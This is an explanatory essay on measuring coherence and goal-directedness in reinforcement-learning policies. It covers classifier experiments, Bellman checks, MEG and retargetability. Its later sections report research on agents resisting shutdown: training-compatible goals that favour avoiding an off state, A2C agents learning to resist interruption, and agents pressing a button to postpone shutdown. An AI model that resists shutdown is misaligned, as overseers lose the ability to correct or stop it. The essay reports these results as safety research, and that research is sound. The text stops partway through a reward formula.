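- Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws an independent reward between −1 and 1 for every transition, and then picks a policy that is optimal for those rewards.

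The coherence of a policy π is then

coherence(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

A policy with a coherence of 4 is four times as likely to come from optimising random rewards as from random choices. Rewards are assigned to transitions here, so two transitions into the same state can have different rewards.

An environment with two states, A and B, is small enough to work out by hand. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other one, which makes four policies. At γ = 0.9 they have these values:

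| In A | In B | Self-loops taken | Share under UPS | Share under URS | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | 2 | 25% | 2.9% | 0.12 |
| Stay | Move | 1 | 25% | 34.0% | 1.36 |
| Move | Stay | 1 | 25% | 34.0% | 1.36 |
| Move | Move | 0 | 25% | 29.2% | 1.17 |

A policy that stays put in whichever of the two states it starts in is rarely optimal. If staying in A gives noticeably more reward than staying in B, an agent in B should move to A. Staying put in both is optimal only when the two self-loops give almost the same reward and moving between the states gives too little to make up the difference.

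The four coherence values average exactly 1, as they do in any environment, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Some policies can therefore have high coherence only if others have low coherence. At γ = 0, all four policies have a coherence of 1, since random rewards favour neither action for a myopic agent.

### From a classifier's guess to a coherence value

With ten states and four actions, there are 4^10 policies, or 1,048,576. Each is optimal for so few reward functions that sampling rewards until it turns up is infeasible. Xu, Ngo and Soto estimate a policy's coherence indirectly, by training a classifier to predict how policies were generated.

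Suppose a fair coin decides whether to produce a policy by URS or by UPS. Write u for the probability that URS produces the policy π and r for the probability that UPS does. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that π came from URS is

p = u / (u + r)

The probability that it came from UPS is 1 − p = r / (u + r). Dividing the first by the second gives

p / (1 − p) = u / r = coherence(π)

If a classifier puts the probability that a policy came from URS at 0.8, the implied coherence is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A probability of 0.5 implies a coherence of 1, and a probability of 0.2 implies 0.25.

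The conversion becomes unstable when p is close to 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the coherence from 99 to 999, so a small classifier error becomes a large error in the estimate. In an appendix, Xu, Ngo and Soto suggest avoiding this by adding intermediate ways of sampling policies, which makes each classifier's task harder, and multiplying the resulting ratios. One possible intermediate method is to draw a random value for each state, then a reward function consistent with those values, and then a policy that is optimal for that reward function.

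The formula gives the coherence of a single policy only if the classifier's input includes the whole policy and its environment. A classifier given only a few features estimates the average coherence of all the policies with those features. For example, if its only input is the number of self-loops, it has to give the same score to two policies with one self-loop each, even if one of them sends the agent on pointless detours.

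### Ten thousand random environments

Xu, Ngo and Soto generated 10,000 deterministic environments, each with ten states, four actions and a discount rate of 0.9. In every state, at least one action is a self-loop. They solved half of the environments for an optimal policy and chose a random policy for the other half, so a classifier that guessed would be right half the time.

For the main experiment, Xu, Ngo and Soto replaced URS with uniform sparsity sampling (USS). An environment with ten states and four actions has 40 transitions. USS picks a whole number k between 1 and 40, gives random rewards to k transitions and sets the rest to zero, so on average about half the transitions have a reward. The researchers consider such reward functions simpler, because there is less to specify, and think that simpler goals should count for more in a definition of coherence.

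They tried logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds up the results, and a neural network with three layers of 64 units. Neither classifier received any information about the rewards, since that would have made the task pointless. The possible inputs were:

- **The raw policy:** the ten chosen actions, the full list of transitions and the discount rate, joined into one long row of numbers.
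- **Loops reached:** for each starting state, how many steps the policy takes to reach a loop and how long that loop is. (A fixed policy in a finite deterministic environment always ends in a loop.)
- **Out-arrows:** the total number of arrows leaving the states that the policy visits.
- **Self-loops:** the number of states in which the policy chooses to stay.

The raw row contains all the information the classifier could need. But whether the policy stays in state 3 depends on both the action it takes there and where that action leads, and logistic regression can't combine the two because it only adds up separate contributions. Xu, Ngo and Soto think a graph neural network, which takes a graph as its input, would be a more principled choice.

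They chose the other features for their connection to optimality or power. They describe an optimal policy as first navigating to a good area of the environment and then looping there. A longer journey gives access to more of the graph, and a longer loop can include more rewards. They took out-arrows and self-loops, as correlates of POWER, from the work of Turner and colleagues.

### Self-loops predict best

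The number of self-loops was the most predictive feature, followed by out-arrows and then distance to a loop. Optimal policies had more out-arrows and fewer self-loops than random ones. Using dense rewards (URS) instead of sparse ones gave roughly similar results.

The post's text ranks the features but doesn't give an accuracy for any of them. It reports that combining features improved accuracy by perhaps 0.01 to 0.04 and that the neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression.

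The small gain from combining features suggests that they overlap. Every state has four actions, so the number of out-arrows along a path depends largely on how many different states the policy visits. A policy that stays where it starts has low values on all three features, because it visits one state, reaches its loop in zero steps and has few out-arrows along its path.

Xu, Ngo and Soto say "with weak confidence" that the signs match what one would expect if coherent policies tend to preserve optionality. But the sign for self-loops has a simpler explanation.

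### Why optimal policies stay put in fewer states

In each state, a random policy picks one of four actions, at least one of which is a self-loop, so on average it chooses a self-loop in at least 2.5 of the ten states.

When γ is near 1 and the agent can get from any state to any other, an optimal policy should head for the loop with the highest average reward from wherever the agent starts. The policy takes one self-loop if that loop is a single state and none if it is longer. Random policies take at most one self-loop only 24% of the time, assuming each state has exactly one. A classifier that labelled policies with zero or one self-loops as optimal, and the rest as random, would be right about 88% of the time in this limit.

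At γ = 0.9 the difference is smaller, because a fairly good loop nearby can be worth more than the best one several steps away. In the two-state example, optimal policies take 0.74 self-loops on average and random ones take 1. As γ approaches 1, the average for optimal policies falls to 0.71.

None of this requires a preference for keeping options open. A policy that stays in seven different states is optimal only if staying is the best action in all seven, and very few reward functions make that true at a high discount rate. Having a self-loop available raises a state's POWER, but this also has little to do with the feature, because every state in these environments has a self-loop whichever policy the agent follows.

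It would be wrong to conclude that optimal agents avoid ending up in self-loops. Suppose each state has one self-loop and three arrows to other random states, and put one random reward on each state instead of on each transition. With γ near 1 and every state reachable from every other, the comparison looks like this:

| | Random policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| States in which it stays put | 2.5 | 1 |
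| Average steps to reach a loop | 1.2 | At least 1.5 |
| Starting states from which it ends in a self-loop | 69% | 100% |

The optimal policy takes fewer self-loops but always ends in one, because all ten starting states lead to the same state. The random policy takes self-loops in more states but sometimes ends in a longer loop. With rewards on transitions, longer loops can also be optimal, so the optimal policy would end in a self-loop less than 100% of the time. In the two-state example, the agent ends in a self-loop under 71% of optimal policies and 75% of random ones.

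The same comparison suggests why distance to a loop is a weaker feature. In the simplified version, optimal policies take at least 1.5 steps to reach a loop against 1.2 for random ones, a small difference compared with 1 self-loop against 2.5.

### Distant loops and distant rewards

In their conclusion, Xu, Ngo and Soto write that coherent policies pursue high-reward areas "even if they are relatively far away". The classifier can't show this directly because it has no information about where the rewards are. The researchers appear to infer it from the distance to a loop, reasoning that a policy that travels farther before looping is probably heading for a high reward.

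Distance to a loop is an uncertain guide to that. If the best loop is next to the starting state, an optimal policy gets there in one step, while a random policy may wander through five states and end up somewhere worthless. A better test would use the sampled rewards after the classification to compare the loop each optimal policy reaches with the nearer loops it passed up. Xu, Ngo and Soto had these rewards because they needed them to solve the environments.

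The example of near and far exits showed that an optimal policy at γ = 0.9 sometimes passes up a nearby reward for a distant one. An experiment could measure how often this happens in random environments. That frequency would depend on γ, and Xu, Ngo and Soto acknowledge that a different discount rate could change all their results.

### Environments without guaranteed self-loops

Xu, Ngo and Soto put a self-loop in every state to mirror the role of 1-cycles in the theorems of Turner and colleagues. This choice also made the best feature more useful. If all four actions in each state led to random states, a random policy would take one self-loop on average rather than 2.5, and would take at most one self-loop 74% of the time. The rule that labels policies with at most one self-loop as optimal would then be right at most 63% of the time, down from 88%.

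They also tried less structured environments, where a classifier found it harder to tell optimal policies from random ones. In one kind, each action leads to all ten states with random probabilities. They sampled one such environment, solved it for 10,000 random reward functions and counted how often each optimal policy came up. The most common policy appeared between one and three times, so they described the distribution as roughly uniform. Random deterministic environments gave a similar but slightly weaker result.

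Transitions this random should produce near-uniformity. Wherever the agent is, any action scatters it over most of the environment, so its choice has little influence on where it will be later. Even a far-sighted agent therefore chooses almost as a myopic one would, mainly by immediate reward. Those rewards are independent draws, so each action is about equally likely to be best.

But the count of repeated policies is weak evidence for this. If these environments also had ten states and four actions, 10,000 draws covered at most 1% of about a million policies. If optimal policies were spread evenly over only a tenth of all policies, a perfect classifier would be right 95% of the time. Yet the most common policy among 10,000 draws would usually appear three times, which fits the reported range.

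Counting matching pairs would have made better use of the same data. If the draws were uniform over the 4^10 policies, about 48 pairs would match by chance. If optimal policies had an average coherence of 10, the expected number would be about 480. With about 48 matches expected even by chance, a run in which no policy appeared twice almost certainly came from an environment with more possible policies, where looking for the most common one reveals even less.

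### Sparse and dense rewards

To measure how simple a policy's goals are, Xu, Ngo and Soto also tried to tell USS policies from URS policies, but their classifiers couldn't. They report that the two methods gave approximately equal results in these environments, and suggest that only extreme differences in sparsity might matter, such as 39 of 40 transitions having no reward compared with every transition having one.

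This is unsurprising given how USS sets rewards. It assigns rewards to 20 transitions on average, and to fewer than five only 10% of the time. The remaining transitions have a reward of zero, which is in the middle of the range from −1 to 1. Under both methods, the optimal policy pursues the few highest rewards in the graph, and there are usually several available.

Even a single reward doesn't always produce a distinctive policy. Xu, Ngo and Soto note that if k is always 1 and every state can reach every other, many policies will have a coherence of 0, since most are not optimal for any such reward function. This is true if the reward is positive, because the agent must keep returning to collect it, but half the draws between −1 and 1 are negative. With a single negative reward, the agent only has to avoid one transition, and every policy that does so is optimal. If we choose randomly among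 these optimal policies and average over the 40 places the negative reward could be, every policy in the environment is equally likely. So with k = 1 and rewards from this range, no policy's coherence could fall below 1/2.

Drawing only positive rewards, or choosing small values of k more often, would make USS a better test of simple goals. Xu, Ngo and Soto mention the second option but say they are unsure which way of weighting sparsity is most principled. The current experiment distinguishes policies that optimise something from policies that don't, but gives no evidence about how simple the thing being optimised is.

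A related problem is that many policies can be optimal at once when there are few rewards. The definition of USS picks one of them at random, but a standard solver's way of breaking ties may leave a pattern that a classifier could learn. The post doesn't describe how the experiment handled ties.

### Are myopic policies incoherent?

A policy could be highly coherent and still harmless if it only ever pursued immediate rewards. Xu, Ngo and Soto reply with a heuristic argument that such policies will tend to have low coherence. Suppose a policy is myopic in some state s, taking action a because it has the highest immediate reward. If a is also optimal in the long run, its reward must be very high. Many other policies that take a in s will then be optimal for the same reward function. Each gets a small share of the probability, so each has low coherence.

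The argument doesn't work for dense rewards. When every transition has its own continuous random reward, ties have zero probability, and there is exactly one optimal policy. A very high reward for action a in state s determines what the agent should do there, but the other rewards still determine what it should do in the other nine states. About a quarter of random policies also take a in s. Sharing that action with many other policies therefore lowers a policy's probability under both URS and UPS, and coherence depends only on the ratio of the two.

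In a deterministic environment, independent random rewards on the transitions favour no action for a fully myopic agent, so the agent is equally likely to have any of the 4^10 policies. Myopic policies therefore have the same distribution as random ones, with an average coherence of 1. Policies that are optimal at γ = 0.9 have a higher average because high-coherence policies are more common among them. In the two-state example, their average is 1.27.

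This holds only on average. Some myopic policies happen to lead from every state to one good loop, and these have high coherence. The argument also implies that if the classifier rates an agent as no more coherent than chance, the agent may be acting at random or maximising its immediate reward perfectly.

### The Bellman check

In the comments on the post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a test that doesn't need a classifier. It uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states one step later:

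value now = the highest available (immediate reward + value of the next state)

If an agent cares only about where it ends up in the far future, there are no immediate rewards on the way, so the value of a state equals the highest value among the states the agent can reach next. The discount rate, which would multiply that highest value, doesn't matter here.

Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, explains this with a number game. The player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99 and is scored only on the final number. Each turn, the player chooses one of four operations, which turn 23 into 23, 25, 22 or 70. The value of holding 23 with five turns left must therefore equal the highest value among those four numbers with four turns left. One can check this without knowing the scores of the final numbers.

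A policy passes the check if some assignment of values makes all its choices consistent. In Wentworth's example of a failure, a player trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, even though the player could have kept the original item each time. The carrot must then be worth more than the cookie, the pizza more than the carrot and the cookie more than the pizza, which is impossible. Giving all three items equal value would remove the contradiction, so the check also needs a rule about ties. One possible rule is that a policy must choose at random between options of equal value, so a policy that always makes the same choice can't be indifferent.

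One of the post's authors objected that every policy is consistent with some value function. Wentworth agreed that this is true if immediate rewards are allowed. One can then choose any values and make the Bellman equation hold by defining each step's reward as the current value minus the best value available next. Without immediate rewards, the check can rule out some policies.

With the rule about ties, the check rejects half the policies in the two-state example. Moving in both states implies that B is better than A and that A is better than B. Staying in both states leads to the same contradiction. A later post, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), gives a larger version of the second case: if every state is reachable at every step, a policy of always staying put can be optimal only when all final states are equally valuable. In an environment with four states, each one step from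 every other, a policy passes only if it sends all four states to the same place. Just 4 of the 256 policies do. Xu, in a follow-up post, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), accordingly calls most random policies "self-contradictory" under Wentworth's definition. (The follow-up mainly applies the classifiers to agents trained in a taxi simulation.)

Moving in both states fails the Bellman check, but its coherence of 1.17 is above average. A guard who patrols between two rooms behaves this way, which makes sense if the guard's job is to keep walking. The patrol fails the Bellman check because the check allows only goals about where the agent ends up. A commenter on Wentworth's post made a similar point about people, who may want to be out of debt eventually and also want to act with honour at every step.

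How many policies the check rejects also depends on the graph. Another commenter pointed out that every policy passes if the agent can never return to a state and there is only one path between any two states. Each choice then leads to a separate branch, and one can always give the chosen branch a higher value than the others. The ten-state environments have a loop in every state, so the check would reject many policies there.

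### Shortest paths to the exits

Ngo's reply in the comments turned the idea into a test that looks at exits. Draw a boundary around a part of the environment that has no rewards, so that only leaving it pays. One can then ask three things about a policy:

1. When it goes to an exit, does it always take the shortest path?
2. For each pair of exits, is there a number k such that it always prefers one exit unless the other is at least k steps closer?
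3. Do these preferences put all the exits in a consistent order?

Ngo would allow a few contradictions. A policy that uses many different exits could still be coherent, because several exits may be about equally good and the agent may start near any of them.

In the earlier trade-off between a near and a far exit, k is the smallest number of steps by which the worse exit must be closer for an agent to choose it. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, k is 4. If a third exit has a reward of 0.4, k is 4 for the second and third exits and 8 for the first and third.

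For an optimal policy with positive rewards, these numbers must be consistent with each other. A policy with k values of 4, 4 and 20 could pass all three of Ngo's questions, but no combination of rewards and discount rate would make it optimal. Checking the sums would make the test stricter. Unlike measuring distance to a loop, it would also detect pointless detours, because it compares the agent's path with the shortest one available.

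### The "do nothing" objection

Another commenter had measured coherence using the eigenvalues of the matrix that lists where the policy sends the agent from each state. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix acts when applied repeatedly. The commenter summed the absolute values of their real parts and treated a low total as a sign of coherence, because it means the agent settles down quickly. One of the authors replied that this was similar to their own measure, the distance to a loop.

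The commenter answered that distance to a loop fails as a measure when there are many loops that a random policy is likely to enter. If "do nothing" is the default action, the agent is in a loop immediately from any starting state. The eigenvalue total then equals the number of states, which is its maximum.

In a deterministic environment, a state outside every loop adds 0 to this total and a self-loop adds 1. A policy that stays put in all ten states therefore has a total of 10, while one that leads all ten states to a single self-loop has a total of 1. If a policy's only loops are self-loops, the total equals the number of self-loops it takes, which was the best feature in the experiment.

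The objection applies directly to the ten-state environments, because the guaranteed self-loop is a "do nothing" action. Xu, Ngo and Soto expected a coherent policy to take longer to reach a loop, because it may travel to a better one, but the commenter expected it to settle quickly, because it would go straight to its destination. Both can be true of a policy that takes the shortest path to a distant loop.

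The eigenvalue measure can also mislead. A loop of two, three or four states adds 2 to the total, and a single loop through all ten states adds about 6.5. By this measure, a policy that follows the ten-state loop would be far less coherent than one that settles in a single state, even if the agent's task were to keep visiting all ten.

Other definitions of goal-directedness are based on how well a policy serves a goal. Vanessa Kosoy's definition uses the goal that a policy pursues most successfully, with a penalty for complicated goals, but Xu, Ngo and Soto think it is impossible to compute. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give a measure for MDPs and algorithms for computing it. They adapt a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

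## Whether trained agents show the same patterns

The policies in the ten-state experiment were either exactly optimal or random. A policy learned by trial and error is usually neither. The agent has limited experience, it may never find the best reward, and its behaviour depends partly on the learning algorithm. The graph features that predict optimal behaviour might therefore not predict what a trained agent does.

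### A taxi with five hundred states

Xu also applied the coherence classifiers to Taxi, a practice problem for reinforcement learning from the OpenAI Gym collection. The agent drives a taxi around a small grid with walls, picks up a passenger and drops them off at the right stop. There are 500 states and six actions: four moves, picking up and dropping off. A delivery gives a reward of 20, an illegal pick-up or drop-off gives −10, and every other step gives −1.

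The agents learned by Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table with an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow each action in each state. After every step, it updates the estimate for the action the agent just took. In each state, the trained policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

In the first run, in April 2024, Xu replaced Taxi's normal rewards with random ones. He trained 100 policies for 1,000 episodes each, 50 with rewards only on terminal states and 50 with rewards everywhere, and used a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Both groups came from the same learning algorithm, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting traces of Q-learning, as it might have if half the policies had been random. It received only the policies, not the Q-tables, because sparse rewards led to much smaller values in the tables.

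With the right settings and enough attempts, the test loss fell below 0.2. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, the classifier typically gave the correct label a probability of about 82%, compared with 50% and a loss of 0.69 for guessing. A network that takes the graph of states as its input reached a loss below 0.2 more reliably than an ordinary one.

Xu then applied the classifiers to three kinds of policy that they had not met in training:

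- Policies trained on Taxi's normal rewards for 20,000 episodes, which were close to optimal.
- Policies that add a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves before choosing one.
- Well-trained policies with 70 to 80 actions changed at random, so that the taxi gets stuck in loops.

As Xu expected, the damaged policies were rated less coherent than the others. But two further tests went badly. Ratings for ordinary Taxi agents began to fall after about 10,000 training episodes, although more training should, if anything, make a policy more coherent. He was also concerned that classifying an agent might take about as much computing power as training it.

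The method also failed on CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle vary continuously, so the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. It would therefore almost never receive a reward attached to a single state again, and sparse rewards become indistinguishable from dense ones. Xu suggested dividing the states into a finite number of cells but didn't try it.

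### What the taxi classifiers picked up

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, repeated the ten-state experiment with 30 independently trained classifiers for each set of features and found the same ranking, with self-loops first. They also redid the Taxi experiment and got less encouraging results.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | On terminal states only | On 1% of states |
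| Training for each policy | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
| Ordinary Taxi agents look | Sparse, but less so after about 10,000 episodes | Dense, however long their training |
| Damaged policies | Less coherent than ordinary ones | About as coherent as ordinary ones |

The rating of ordinary agents is now stable, but it is the opposite of what Xu had found before. Xu and Rivera suggest that loops explain this result. In Taxi, the agent can earn the large reward only once, because the episode ends when the passenger arrives. An agent with random rewards on a few states can go to one of them and collect its reward repeatedly. If the classifier has learned to associate sparse rewards with this repetition, it will put a Taxi agent in the other group. The rating also depends on how sparse the rewards are. When Xu and Rivera changed the share of states with rewards, all the policies moved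 closer to the sparse group.

In a further test, Xu and Rivera took the damaged policies and swapped north with south, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. A taxi that follows a swapped policy drives the wrong way everywhere, but the classifiers' rating didn't change. A policy that stayed put in a state still stays put after the swap, because picking up and dropping off have no effect in most states. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays where it is.

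That fits the ten-state results, in which the number of self-loops was the best single feature. It also helps explain another result, from a test of a classifier that separates trained policies from random ones. The researchers took ordinary Taxi agents and replaced about half of their self-loops with moves. They expected the altered policies to look less optimised, since a good policy should stay in a high-reward state. Instead, the classifier rated them as even more clearly trained than the originals. In Taxi, a random policy stays put in more than 160 of the 500 states, because two of the six actions usually do nothing. Removing self-loops therefore makes a policy look less random, whether or not the policy serves any goal.

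Xu and Rivera call these generalisation tests inconclusive. I think they could have learned more from exact solutions. They describe finding optimal policies in Taxi as intractable, but value iteration can easily handle its 500 states and six actions. Comparing the trained policies with exactly optimal ones for the same rewards would have shown how much of the pattern comes from the environment and how much from Q-learning.

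They also tried the Bellman check on a Taxi agent during training. For each entry in the table, they measured the gap between the estimated value of an action and the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Without immediate rewards, this gap should shrink to zero as the agent learns, but it grew.

The gap had to grow in Taxi, because in a fully trained table it is exactly the size of the immediate reward. Four of the six actions give a reward of −1 and the other two usually give −10, so the average gap should approach about 4. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent was coherent.

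### Sparse and dense training of a language model

Xu and Rivera extended the comparison between sparse and dense rewards to LLaMA-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In the dense version, the model learned from its errors on every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, while in the sparse versions it learned from only one or ten random tokens.

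They trained a classifier on the models' internal activations and tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of problems, Orca-Math. It correctly rated the one-token models sparsest, followed by the ten-token models and then the dense ones. Its accuracy was above 70% for dense training. In another test, the classifier labelled models as sparse about 66% of the time when they were trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones and gives one signal per answer.

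This is some evidence that the density of the training signal affects the model in a way that can be detected on new data. But the link to the earlier environments is loose. A sparse reward in an MDP makes an agent plan a route to a distant state, while a sparse loss here skips most of the tokens and doesn't require the model to plan any further ahead to do well on the rest. Dense training may also change the model more. The classifier became more accurate as fine-tuning went on, as one would expect if it partly measures the amount of change. The experiment didn't test whether either kind of model keeps its options open.

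### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The classifiers compare a policy with a large population of other policies. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this comparison with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well a goal predicts what one agent does.

The measure needs a prediction for agents of any competence, since a clumsy agent can still have a goal. For each level of success at the goal, the prediction is the most random policy that reaches that level. A single number β controls the level. At β = 0 the predicted policy is fully random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal one. The score is then

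MEG = highest value over β of E[sum over decisions of (log p(action) − log(1/n))]

Here p(action) is the predicted probability of the action the agent takes, n is the number of available actions, and E averages over the agent's behaviour. The score is zero if predictions based on the goal are no better than chance.

In MacDermott and colleagues' simplest example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 80%. The average log-probability of that prediction is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, as does one that always avoids it, because the cheese's location predicts their behaviour equally well.

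They tested the measure in Cliffworld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping on a cliff along the top row, while the wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The goal square gives a reward of 10, the cliff gives −10 and every other square gives −1. They then widened the goal region from one square to a strip along the top row and the back column, and solved each version for an optimal policy:

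| Length of the goal region | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best-fitting reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies are optimal, but the score for the environment's own reward falls by more than half between the first row and the third. As the goal region grows, more policies do well by accident, so doing well is weaker evidence of having that goal. (The small rise in the last row shows that the relationship isn't perfectly regular.)

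For the last column, an algorithm searched for the reward function that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The score in this column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour well. The search can miss the best reward function, and in the first row it found one that scored lower than the true one.

An agent with several good exits may go to the nearest one and look as though it never wanted the others. An agent that keeps its options open and then uses only one would give the same impression. An agent's behaviour in one environment can't show which alternatives it would have accepted.

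MEG is also sensitive to mistakes, which trained agents often make. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies that act at random with a certain probability and optimally otherwise. At 10% random actions, the score for the environment's reward was only 2.4, although the best-fitting reward still scored 26.1. MEG uses the agent's total reward to set β, and near a cliff, occasional random actions reduce that total to something like what a much less purposeful agent would get.

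A theorem in the same work limits what a high score can show about power. If an agent's actions can affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the agent must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. When an agent reliably stays switched on, MEG can register this as a goal, but it can't distinguish wanting to be on for its own sake from needing to be on for something else.

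### Training processes that can be retargeted

These experiments measure agents after training. Another approach is to work out theoretically which properties of a training process would extend the results for optimal policies to trained ones. Turner and Tadepalli propose retargetability. They treat training as a procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a probability for each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some reshuffling of the setting turns every case in which A is more likely into one in which B is more likely. With n suitable reshufflings, the n-to-one ratio from the fork also applies.

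The definition doesn't require the agent to do well. At the fork with exit A on the left and exits B and C on the right, suppose a learner finds the best exit in 70% of training runs and ends up at a random exit in the rest. The learner goes right in 20% of runs if A has the largest reward, and in 90% if B or C has it. Averaged over the six ways to distribute three different rewards, it goes right in 2/3 of runs, as an optimal agent does.

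This works because the learner treats the three exits alike. Suppose instead that it never discovers the right corridor in 60% of runs and chooses perfectly in the other 40%. The trained agent then goes left more often than right for all six distributions, so no reshuffling of rewards can make it favour the right side, even though that side has more exits.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the importance of exploration with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple. Rewards are so rare that most learning algorithms do badly. DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, doesn't learn to leave the first room. Treasure in other rooms can't affect what it learns, so it isn't retargetable towards leaving. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for hard exploration problems, can reach much more of the game and should therefore be far more retargetable.

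They argue this without training any agents. In their example, the agent gets a reward at the end for each item it holds, with a different positive weight for keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains a key, and an agent that explores three more rooms can also get a sword. They reason that if an agent stays in the first room, it must value the key more than the sword, so swapping the two weights will make it leave to get the sword.

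An optimal agent doesn't quite face this trade-off, because the possible outcomes include holding both items, which is always worth more than holding the key alone. An agent that has learned to get both would leave regardless of the weights. The trade-off matters only for a learner that can get either item but hasn't learned to get both.

An agent's tendencies also depend on which outcomes its learning procedure can be retargeted towards. Suppose the agent will die unless its first action is to climb down a ladder, and it has four other actions. A simple learner that tries each first action and picks the one with the best immediate reward will favour the other four at least four to one, and so will usually die. A learner that can direct the agent towards different later outcomes will tend to climb down, because surviving lets the agent reach more of them. Myopic and far-sighted agents differ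 in the same way, but here the difference comes from the algorithm instead of the discount rate.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms become more retargetable as they improve, because a useful algorithm can train agents for many different tasks. They also conjecture that if a procedure approaches a retargetable one as it runs for longer, it will show the same tendency after some finite time. How long this takes depends on how far away the rewards are. In the example with one near exit and several far exits five steps beyond it, value iteration that starts from zero needs six rounds of updates before a far reward affects the value at Start, so if it stops earlier, the number of far exits makes no difference.

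The designer's choice of reward remains a problem for this argument, as it was for optimal policies.

### Goals that fit the training rewards

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar take the training rewards as given. Training tests an agent in only some situations, so many different goals may be consistent with the rewards it received. They call these training-compatible goals and assume that the agent learns one of them. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can accept or avoid shutdown, and show that, under simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

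A small example shows why one might expect this. Suppose an agent trains in an environment with nine exits and learns to go to exit A. Every goal compatible with this behavior ranks A above the other eight exits, but training does not determine how much the agent values Off, a shutdown state it never encountered. The agent then has to choose between A and Off. If its values for all ten states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, Off is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. Off therefore beats A with probability 1/10, so the agent avoids shutdown under 90% of compatible goals.

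The agent avoids Off here even though the new situation offers only one exit on each side. A was the best of nine exits in training, so it is probably good relative to the whole distribution. If training had included only A and one other exit, Off would beat A with probability 1/3. With no training, the probability would be 1/2.

The example assumes that shutdown is absent from training. If the agent had faced the same choice in training and learned to go to Off, every compatible goal would rank Off above A. The example also assumes that the agent values unfamiliar states as if their rewards were drawn from the same distribution as those of familiar states. A real learning algorithm may generalise more systematically, for example by treating Off like the familiar state it most resembles. The number of compatible goals is then weak evidence about which goal the agent will learn. Turner's later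 objection, that reward usually shapes a policy without becoming its goal, also applies to this argument.

### Agents that can postpone shutdown

A direct way to test these ideas is to train agents in environments where they can affect when they are shut down. In 2017, Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent in a "Safe Interruptibility" gridworld. According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), agents trained with the Rainbow algorithm allowed shutdown, while those trained with the A2C algorithm learned to resist it.

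An earlier analysis by Orseau and Armstrong had predicted that Rainbow would allow interruption. Rainbow is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the reward the agent could get by choosing the best action at each later step, so an interruption need not lower its estimate for the action that came before. A2C learns from the rewards that actually follow, and an interruption reduces those. So two agents in the same environment with the same rewards can respond differently to shutdown because they learn differently.

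Thornley and colleagues built nine gridworlds in which the agent collects coins until its time runs out. One cell contains a button that gives the agent extra time. In their main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a four-step run and a coin worth 3 in an eight-step run. Each coin disappears once the agent takes it.

They trained ten "default" agents, with the value of each coin as the reward. The algorithm was REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. These are typical results from four of the gridworlds:

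| Gridworld | Best coin in the short run | Best coin in the long run | What default agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 2 | 3 | Press the button and take the 3 |
| Fewer For Longer | 3 | 1 | Leave the button alone and take the 3 |
| One Coin Only | 1 | 1 (the same coin) | Leave the button alone and take the 1 |
| Hidden Treasure | 1 | 3, but far away | Press the button and take a nearer 2 |

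The default agents postponed shutdown when running longer let them reach a better coin, and otherwise accepted the earlier shutdown. They showed no general preference for running longer. This is consistent with Corollary 6.14, but the gridworlds don't test it, because the corollary compares numbers of reward functions and doesn't predict an agent's behavior under any particular one. A proper test would repeatedly place coins of random value on the grid and measure how often trained agents press the button.

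In Hidden Treasure, distance affects trained agents in a second way, by making rewards harder to find. An optimal agent ignores a distant reward only if the delay reduces its value too much. But the agents Thornley and colleagues trained in this gridworld collected much less than the maximum discounted coin value available for their length of run. They missed the coin worth 3 mainly because they kept finding the coin worth 2 first, rather than because of the delay. An agent choosing at random among four moves follows a particular six-step route about once in 4,000 attempts, and a particular twelve-step route about once in 17 million. Trained agents may therefore look more short-sighted than their discount rate implies.

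### Making agents indifferent to the length of a run

Thornley and colleagues wanted agents that collect coins well but have no preference between a short run and a long one. They grouped runs into series of 64 and reduced the reward for whichever length the agent had already chosen more often in that series. The agent couldn't tell which run of the series it was in. The reward for a coin of value c in run i is

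λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

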